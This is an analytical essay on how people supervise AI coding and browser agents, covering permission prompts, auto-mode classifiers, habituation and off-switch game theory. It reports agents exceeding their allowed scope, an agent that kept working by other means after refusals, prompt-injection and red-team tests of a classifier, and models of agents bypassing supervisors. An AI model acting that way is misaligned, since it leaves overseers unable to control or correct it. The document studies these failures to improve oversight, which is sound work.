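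The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up with one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond, and concluded that such a driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Earlier in the trip, the system had alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and the operator took manual control within three seconds. But the tablet that connected the operator with the system gave no alert before the crash. Uber was relying on the operator to notice by eye what its software had failed to recognize.

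Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one less than five months before the crash, while its rival Cruise used two (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB found that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. Uber switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two could interfere with each other. In simulations by Volvo, which made the car, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

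The board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Cameras in the car recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

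The sampling objection does not excuse looking away for 26.5 seconds when a hazard allows two to four seconds for a response, whatever the car's record on that route. But a single crash cannot show that a second person would have prevented it. Choosing to watch television also differs from missing a signal while looking for one, although the NTSB regards long distraction as a typical effect of complacency.

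An AI agent can delete a file or send a message in less time than the operator had, so a supervisor who checks every 22 minutes has no chance of stopping it, however quickly people can take over once they notice. Occasional checks are suited to damage that builds up gradually, but enforced limits have to prevent a single disastrous action.

### What experienced users of coding agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how people supervise Claude Code in ordinary use. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can let it approve its actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this for the whole session about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they did it over 40% of the time.

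Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each action while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It sees the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder, a technology news site, is more skeptical of the same figures and says experienced users don't intervene much more often.

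The change in settings probably explains part of the rise. Users who see a permission prompt can refuse the action, but those who have switched prompts off can object only by interrupting. Suppose all sessions have the same number of turns, and everyone, whatever their experience, interrupts 1% of turns in sessions with prompts and 21% in sessions without them. Moving from 20% to 40% automatic approval would then raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%, even though nobody watches more closely. The true rates are unlikely to be so far apart, but finding out whether people intervene more would still require counting refusals and interruptions together.

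Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. They may also have differed from other users from the start. The figures cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent frustrating had probably stopped using it long before reaching that number.

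The reasons for interrupting are informative too. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions:

| Reason for the interruption | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

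Of the reasons for interrupting an agent, only giving context or a correction clearly suggests that the person was following the substance of the work. A person can notice that an agent is stuck without reading any of its work. If experienced users interrupt for each reason in the same proportions, they give context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

Inside Anthropic, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that the number of interventions depends on how often the agent needs help as well as how closely people watch it.

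Anthropic's interpretation could still be right, and experienced users clearly don't ignore the agent entirely. But the study counts only the times people stepped in. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, it would also need to count the faults users let pass before it could establish either good monitoring or complacency. Software is also a favorable case, as Anthropic points out, because users can test the result before they release it.

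### Short waits

Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, and even at the peak in January 2026, only one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. A single turn is therefore usually far too short for the decline in vigilance that Mackworth measured. Supervisors more often have to decide what to do during a wait of a minute or two.

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten of them often watched the agent for errors, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's trace hard to follow, and watching felt like a waste of time. Eleven said they switched to other work. One regularly missed the end of a run even while watching for it.

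The researchers then observed 16 people using an agent to build small web applications or make short videos. With the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds, and participants left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits. One participant described the effect of repeatedly checking back as "your vigilance is everywhere".

The study shows that supervisors now commonly work under conditions close to those that produced complacency in the 1993 experiments, in which people missed failures only when they had other tasks. It did not plant errors and count how many of them people caught, so it cannot confirm that finding for AI agents.

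Pu and colleagues also tested a remedy, a side panel called Sidecar. It read the agent's work as it happened and listed choices the agent had made that the instructions did not cover. Participants could discuss these choices in the panel without affecting the work. With the panel, they left the tab in only 7 of 63 waits. Six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One of them said that without the panel, they had not understood what the agent was doing until they saw the finished application.

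With the panel, participants' median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. Many also said they paid more attention to the panel than to the code, which might have made decisions missing from the panel harder to notice. They used the panel for about 15 minutes, and five mentioned its novelty, which may wear off.

### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Agents that use a web browser come across pages designed to manipulate their users. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. The agents they tested sometimes noticed the trick and went along with it anyway. One reasoned that it had nothing to do because the box was already ticked.

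Twenty-two people then did half of the tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's browser agent Operator on the other half. They supervised by watching a recording of the agent, which they could pause, and they could skip the rest if they disagreed with its actions. Tang and colleagues report that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two.

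Even the ten improvements do not all reflect good supervision. When Operator worked alone in an earlier part of the study, it avoided the trap in 11 tasks without help. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, a supervisor who did nothing would have avoided all 11. The better test is the five tasks in which Operator had stopped to ask for confirmation:

| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
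|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded consent | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

People did better on four of the five designs, but they still fell for the last two most of the time. People who worked alone also found these two hard, so the agent seems to have asked for help where its supervisor was least able to give it. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so one person changes it by about nine points.

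Much of the benefit came from caution. Participants often abandoned a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided a trap they had not recognized. Abandoning a task had no penalty in the experiment, but at work they would then have had to do it themselves.

People also saw less when they watched the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Some looked only at the product the agent had chosen or the one tab it had opened. One participant returned to the website later and realized that the agent might have picked a smaller trash bag than they wanted. The difference is small, and a recording gives people less reason to explore than a live page does.

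The narrowing would also matter for the customer list. Someone who follows the agent's merges one by one will see the pairs it joined but not the duplicates it overlooked. Each time the supervisor looks in, part of that minute is worth spending on records the agent has left alone.

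## Approving actions one at a time

A permission prompt makes the agent wait, so the supervisor does not have to be looking at the right moment. The prompt can stop a single disastrous action, which occasional checks cannot do, but only if the supervisor reads it and judges the action correctly.

### What a prompt assumes about its reader

The harness compares each tool call with a set of rules before running it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalog of deployed agents, reports that Claude Code needed approval to run commands, edit files, and read files outside the folder where it started. The user can approve the action, refuse it, or tell the software to stop asking about such commands.

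Approving actions one at a time assumes that people can tell what a command will do by reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 user reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, part of the problem was an approval prompt that showed a command but not its effect. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

The person reading an approval prompt also has to remember what the agent did earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and, several steps later, asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the prompt that sending the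 file would break the instruction.

A system of prompts further assumes that people read the two-hundredth as carefully as the first.

### Anthropic's trial

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of that assumption. The company was about to stop showing most prompts by default. In auto mode, a classifier (a separate language model) judges the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. New sessions on most individual and team plans started in this mode from August 14.

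A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier:

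| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so adding the person raises the total by only about 0.6 percentage points. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught six, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people.

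People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts. As a rough illustration, suppose the rate is 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If a dangerous command is placed at random among 200 prompts, the supervisor has an 8% chance of catching it (0.25 × 17% + 0.75 × 5%). If there are only 20 prompts, the chance is 17%.

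### How far to trust the trial

The testers had no personal stake in the files, and someone whose own work was at risk might have read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it did not, the people who saw it late may have been those who clicked through prompts fastest, and the decline from 17% to 5% would partly reflect differences between the testers who saw it early and those who saw it late.

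The trial also tested only clearly dangerous commands, which Anthropic designed the classifier to recognize. It included no actions that were dangerous only because of something the supervisor knew. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behavior. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and he asks for more independent confirmation.

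Two smaller experiments suggest that the human figure depends heavily on the setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated personal assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe.

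| Experiment | How common unsafe requests were | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

People refused requests far more often when unsafe ones were common and judging them was the whole task. The experiments differ in many other ways, and some of Yan's participants may simply have wanted the lounge pass. Real work resembles Anthropic's trial more closely in this respect, because dangerous actions are rare and the supervisor is trying to do something else.

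The classifier caught 800 commands that people missed, and people caught six that the classifier missed, so the flaws in the trial are unlikely to have reversed the result for obviously dangerous commands. The trial does not establish that the classifier judges ambiguous commands better than a careful owner does.

### What usage data add

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because if one action in 500 were harmful, someone who judged every prompt perfectly would still approve 99.8% of them.

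The 39% rejection rate for plans is more informative because it shows that users do object when they have something substantial to judge. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes, and a plan contains many more choices a user might dislike than a single command does.

Users' settings show more directly that people want to avoid prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In the study of damaged files, 80 of the 290 reports involved such automatic approval, although reports of damage cannot show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

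Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

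This is much weaker evidence than the trial. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or their care, and a model's grades can be wrong. Counting only flagged sessions could also create the difference. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involve serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 sessions in total with manual approval and 2,625 in auto mode, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. A sound comparison would use the share of all sessions in each mode that ended in serious harm.

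### Why people stop reading

Research on computer security warnings suggests that what software companies often call approval fatigue is habituation, a weaker response to something that keeps appearing. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a research review, describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to two after three exposures. Some of that drop is sensible, because nobody needs to read an identical message again. Habituation is riskier with an agent's prompts, because they look alike but cover different actions.

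Habituation also shows in the brain. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) used brain scans to study how responses weaken as warnings repeat (*Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*). Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) combined brain scans and eye tracking with a field experiment (*Tuning out security warnings*). In the field experiment, people heeded permission warnings much less often over three weeks, but the decline was much slower when the appearance of the warning kept changing.

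Habituation can spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports an online experiment in which people who had become used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning they had never seen before, and heeded it less. The paper attributes this to habituation rather than fatigue.

Distinguishing fatigue from habituation matters because tired people need a rest, whereas habituated people need fewer prompts or prompts that look different. Habituation also differs from the vigilance decrement, which grows with time on watch. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial fits the older research, but the number of prompts and the time spent working rise together, so fatigue, habituation or the vigilance decrement could explain it. It could also reflect reasonable learning, since someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has grounds to expect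 another. The trial therefore supports the finding that people respond less to repeated requests, but it doesn't establish that habituation is the reason. Changing how prompts look appears to be untested with AI agents.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that a system which asks about more actions can be less safe, because each routine question uses up attention needed later for a dangerous one.

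### How practitioners say they decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. People could choose more than one answer about how they handle requests:

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
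| Check mainly the name of the file | 31.8% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

These are self-reports from volunteers, many of them from the researchers' contacts and online communities. The true level of care is probably lower. One interviewee said the requests kept being similar, "so after that, I stopped caring".

People are more cautious about some requests than others. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Sixty-two percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of the machine. Interviewees also cared whether they could undo an action, which ordinary prompts rarely show.

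Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem much more careful when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey cannot show why, but it gives little reason to hope that warning supervisors about the dangers will make them read approval prompts.

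### Tests of automated screening

If people stop reading approval requests, the case for using a classifier instead depends on how often it is wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 tool calls by its employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to.

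Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. After Apollo Research attacked the classifier and Anthropic strengthened it, its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack the agent through instructions hidden in material it read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so there was almost nothing for the classifier to prevent.

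Independent researchers have found much higher error rates on ambiguous requests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Some actions never reached the classifier. Among those it judged, it let through 70.3% of the actions that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues describe these tasks as a different workload from Anthropic's, so the results do not contradict the company's 17%.

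A test from November 2026 helps explain the errors. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own. Of the 143 actions that exceeded what the answer key allowed, 132 broke only rules like this one, which were not in the request or in anything the agent had read.

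The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and had each product judge the same actions again:

| Product | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Using a stronger model for the classifier did not consistently help. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Much of what looks like poor screening therefore results from briefing the agents incompletely.

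The result has limits. Yang and colleagues took the rules from the answer key, so none were missing, whereas a real supervisor would forget some. Claude Code's figures rest on only 24 forbidden actions, and the classifier judged them inconsistently, approving 13 the first time, then 10 and 16 when the researchers resubmitted the original requests.

A human supervisor should have the advantage when rules are unstated, since only the supervisor knows whose files the agent may delete. Anthropic's trial could not have shown this advantage, because anyone could see that the commands it used were dangerous. No study appears to have compared the two on ambiguous actions in the supervisor's own work.

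### Asking less often

The simplest alternative is to ask only about actions that are hard to undo. Suppose this reduces 200 prompts to 20. At the step rates from Anthropic's trial, the supervisor would catch a dangerous action 17% of the time if it is among the 20, compared with 8% among the 200. Asking less often is therefore better, even if the list of hard-to-undo actions misses some dangerous ones, as long as a dangerous action has at least a 47% chance of triggering a prompt.

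But 17% is still a poor rate, and the list is difficult to write because a command's effects may depend on files that the prompt doesn't show. Prompts about irreversible actions should also look different from other notifications, in case users who have learned to ignore those notifications start to ignore the prompts too.

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one large one, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with that decision. But people approve the plan before anyone knows how the agent will carry out the steps. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, people trusted most of the flawed plans, and good plans often led to wrong results.

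Hard prohibitions need no attention once they are in place. Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets outside the company. Users who want to take those actions must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Like other enforced limits, hard prohibitions can block legitimate work, and people seem reluctant to commit to them. Thirty-five of the participants in Yan's experiment set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "never" for only 16.

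The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unwanted actions they covered. Rules that only made the software ask first gave little protection, because participants approved 133 of the 199 unwanted actions it asked about. People with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than people who were asked about every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Yan added some participants to the group with rules after the random assignment had ended, and can't say why participants approved so much.

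Automated screening takes almost none of the supervisor's time and does not deteriorate over a long session. It handles ambiguity poorly, so it works best with a written scope. When it wrongly blocks an action, the agent can often find another way to proceed, which limits the harm but creates another problem. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on by other means. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusal. A supervisor who refuses an action should therefore specify whether the method or the aim is off limits. Even with automated screening, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

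### Asking better questions

A prompt can also give the reader more to judge. Hossain and colleagues compared four versions, each with 20 people:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
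| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version would explain that the attachment contains material from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organizing it was uncertain, at 7.9 percentage points with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 19.7. Answering 200 of the better prompts would take an hour and 51 minutes, compared with 54 minutes for the short description, so they are practical only if there are few of them.

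Software can sometimes find out an action's consequences by trying it first. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs each command in an isolated environment, records what changes and gives this evidence to a model that decides whether to keep the result. Harm occurred in 6.7% of 682 tasks with this system, compared with 14.8% under auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. The auto mode they tested used another company's model as the classifier, so the 14.8% does not measure Anthropic's product. Trying an action first also cannot undo effects outside the isolated environment, such as a sent email.

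For the customer list, the methods can be combined:

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and comparing records | Runs without a prompt | Changes nothing |
| Merging records in the working copy | Runs without a prompt after the first 50 records | The original list allows the supervisor to undo it |
| Emailing customers | Blocked by the software | The job never requires it |
| Any other command | Judged by a classifier that has the written briefing | Nobody can list every command in advance |
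| Replacing the original list with the cleaned copy | Requires the supervisor's approval | Affects everyone who uses the list |

If the software asked about each of the 180 merges, answering at the speed of the short prompts would take 49 minutes and cost about $41. This arrangement lets the supervisor spend a few minutes on the one prompt that matters. That prompt should show that 820 records will replace the original 1,000, that 38 of them still need a decision, and whether a backup exists.

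## When the agent should stop and ask

The prompt about replacing the original customer list appears because the supervisor decided in advance to require approval for that action. But nobody can list in advance every doubt that will come up, such as whether a woman who appears under two surnames is one customer or two. The agent has to notice such doubts itself and judge whether they are worth the supervisor's time.

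### A rule for asking

Let p be the chance that the agent's choice is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the chance that the supervisor corrects a wrong choice when asked, and c the loss from interrupting the supervisor. The expected loss is pL if the agent goes ahead and c + p(1 − d)L if it asks. Asking is therefore better when pdL is greater than c, that is, when p is greater than c/(dL).

Suppose a mistake costs $100 and an interruption takes five minutes of the supervisor's time, which costs $4.17 at $50 an hour. If the supervisor catches every mistake, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 4.2%. The testers in Anthropic's trial caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and if the supervisor catches mistakes at that rate, the agent should ask only when its chance of being wrong is above 31%. However, that catch rate comes from routine permission prompts, and a supervisor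 would probably answer more carefully if the agent said what it was unsure about.

The rule leaves out wrong corrections. If the supervisor catches 70% of mistakes and never changes a correct choice to a wrong one, the threshold for asking is 6%. If the supervisor also turns 5% of correct choices into mistakes, the threshold doubles to about 12%. The rule also leaves out the time the agent spends waiting and the supervisor's annoyance, which may make them read the next question less carefully. But it undervalues an answer that settles many later cases.

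### Mixed initiative and learning to defer

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft studied systems in which either the person or the software can take the next step. His example, LookOut, read an email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing when the probability was low, opened the calendar when it was high, and asked the user when it was in between. The two thresholds depended on how bad it would be for the user if LookOut acted wrongly, failed to act when it should have, or asked a question.

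Later researchers trained software to make this choice from data. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel call the method learning to defer. The software learns which cases to pass to a human expert, based partly on how accurate the expert is on each kind of case. If the software has a 70% chance of being right and the expert only 60%, it should keep the case even though it is unsure. The method requires records of the expert's past decisions, which a supervisor delegating a new kind of task doesn't have.

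An AI agent can be instructed to follow a rough version of the rule. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open and must ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. A rating of 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they did not state. But the threshold does not depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do, so the agent would ask about naming a file as readily as about deleting it.

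### The off-switch game

Asking helps only if the agent accepts the answer, including an order to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an agent has a reason to do so. In the game, a robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to decide whether to switch the robot off. The robot aims to benefit the person but is unsure whether the action would do so.

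Suppose the customer-list agent could replace the original list without asking. It estimates a 60% chance that this would be worth $100 to the supervisor and a 40% chance that it would cost $100, perhaps because another department uses the old record numbers. Its choices then have these expected values:

| Agent's choice | Supervisor always right | Right 75% of the time | Right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
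| Act at once | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Switch itself off | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wait for the supervisor | $60 | $35 | $10 |

A supervisor who is always right allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth $40 more than acting, which is the 40% chance of a mistake multiplied by the $100 loss, as in the rule for asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the supervisor is rational, and is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad.

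The advantage shrinks as the supervisor makes more mistakes, and in this example it disappears at 60% accuracy. The paper illustrates this with a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the toddler an off switch. The paper assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake, so its model of human error is milder than the one in the table.

Overconfidence weakens the result even when the supervisor is perfect. If the agent puts the chance of a good outcome at 99% when it is really 60%, it values acting at $98 and waiting at $99. The apparent $1 gain from waiting is less than the $4.17 cost of an interruption, although the true gain is $40. An agent that is completely certain expects no gain from waiting and will bypass any supervisor it expects to make mistakes. Making the agent as uncertain as possible would leave it of little use.

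### Replies and later models

Several researchers have questioned the game's assumptions. The robot faces no penalty for consulting the person, and Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results depend on this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes two other objections. Carey showed that an agent with wrong assumptions about the person's values or rationality can still resist correction. Milli and colleagues found that when people make mistakes, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys every order. But the agent needs a good model of those preferences, and a supervisor cannot easily tell whether it has one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to other kinds of human error.

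The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

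| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person's best policy is to stop it on version 1.0 and let it continue on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs code for version 1.0 without asking, because the worst result is only −1, and waits when it has code for version 2.0. So an agent that shares the person's aims can have a reason to act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

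If the agent could tell the person which version the code was for, the person could choose correctly every time, for an average payoff of 2. The agent's question should therefore include what it knows and the person doesn't. However, Garber and colleagues also prove that exchanging only some information, or giving the person more information, can mean that the agent defers less under the best policy.

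In newer models of oversight, asking is a routine choice. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent chooses whether to act or ask while the person chooses whether to trust or oversee, and the person can override the agent only if it has asked. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) also gives each side information the other lacks. The person knows what they want, and the agent knows how good its proposals are likely to be.

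The off-switch results are proofs about idealized agents. They give a reason to design agents to be uncertain about what their supervisors want, but they do not show whether an agent built on a language model will notice that it is uncertain.

### Do AI agents notice what is missing?

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether asking questions helps agents solve software problems when details are missing. A language model shortened the descriptions of 500 real problems, leaving out details such as error messages. Another model had the full description and answered the agent's questions as a user would. When the instructions required asking, all six models solved significantly more problems than with the short description alone, with gains of up to 74%. Their success rates were between 54% and 89% of those they achieved with the full description.

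Without such instructions, the agents almost never asked. In a further test, the researchers gave agents either the full or the short description and let them choose:

| Model and instruction | Asked when details were missing | Asked when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, told it may ask | 56% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told that asking is critical | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, told it may ask | 19% | 0% |
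| Claude Sonnet 3.5, told that asking is critical | 90% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told that asking is critical | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, either instruction | 0% | 0% |

Only the two Claude Sonnet models distinguished complete descriptions from shortened ones reasonably well. Llama asked questions almost regardless of need, so users could not infer from a question that their request was incomplete. Incomplete requests from real users usually contain more technical detail than the shortened descriptions did, so their gaps may be harder to notice.

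The better agents searched the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged four questions and learned almost as much as Qwen 3 Coder did with six. Some models asked about technical details that a user would probably not know.

One way to improve detection is to give the job to a separate agent. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on shortened versions of the same kind of problem. One agent wrote the code while another watched for missing information. Edwards and Schuster compared this pair with several other arrangements:

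| Arrangement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Short description, no questions | 54.8% |
| One agent that checks for gaps at every turn | 61.2% |
| Separate agent that looks for gaps | 69.4% |
| One agent that is told the description is incomplete and must ask | 70.4% |
| Full description | 70.8% |

The pair did nearly as well as an agent that knew something was missing. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post on the research, reports that the pair asked questions on about 68.8% of the problems, with an average of three on each. It solved 77% of the others, about as many as the agent that could not ask. These figures imply that asking raised the success rate from about 44% to 66% on the problems where the pair asked. If each question took five minutes of the supervisor's time, asking would be worthwhile when a failed task costs more than about $59. If the supervisor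 could answer all three in one five-minute interruption, the threshold would fall to about $19.

Asking more questions did not guarantee better results. With the model Kimi K2.6, the pair asked questions on 87% of the problems, averaging almost nine on each, and solved the same 69.4%.

Newer agents still have trouble with tasks they cannot complete without an answer from a person. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on tasks with missing facts that only a person could supply. Agents given all the facts solved 80–90% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When agents lacked the facts but could ask for them, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3% with default settings. Tuned instructions raised these figures to 53% and 15%.

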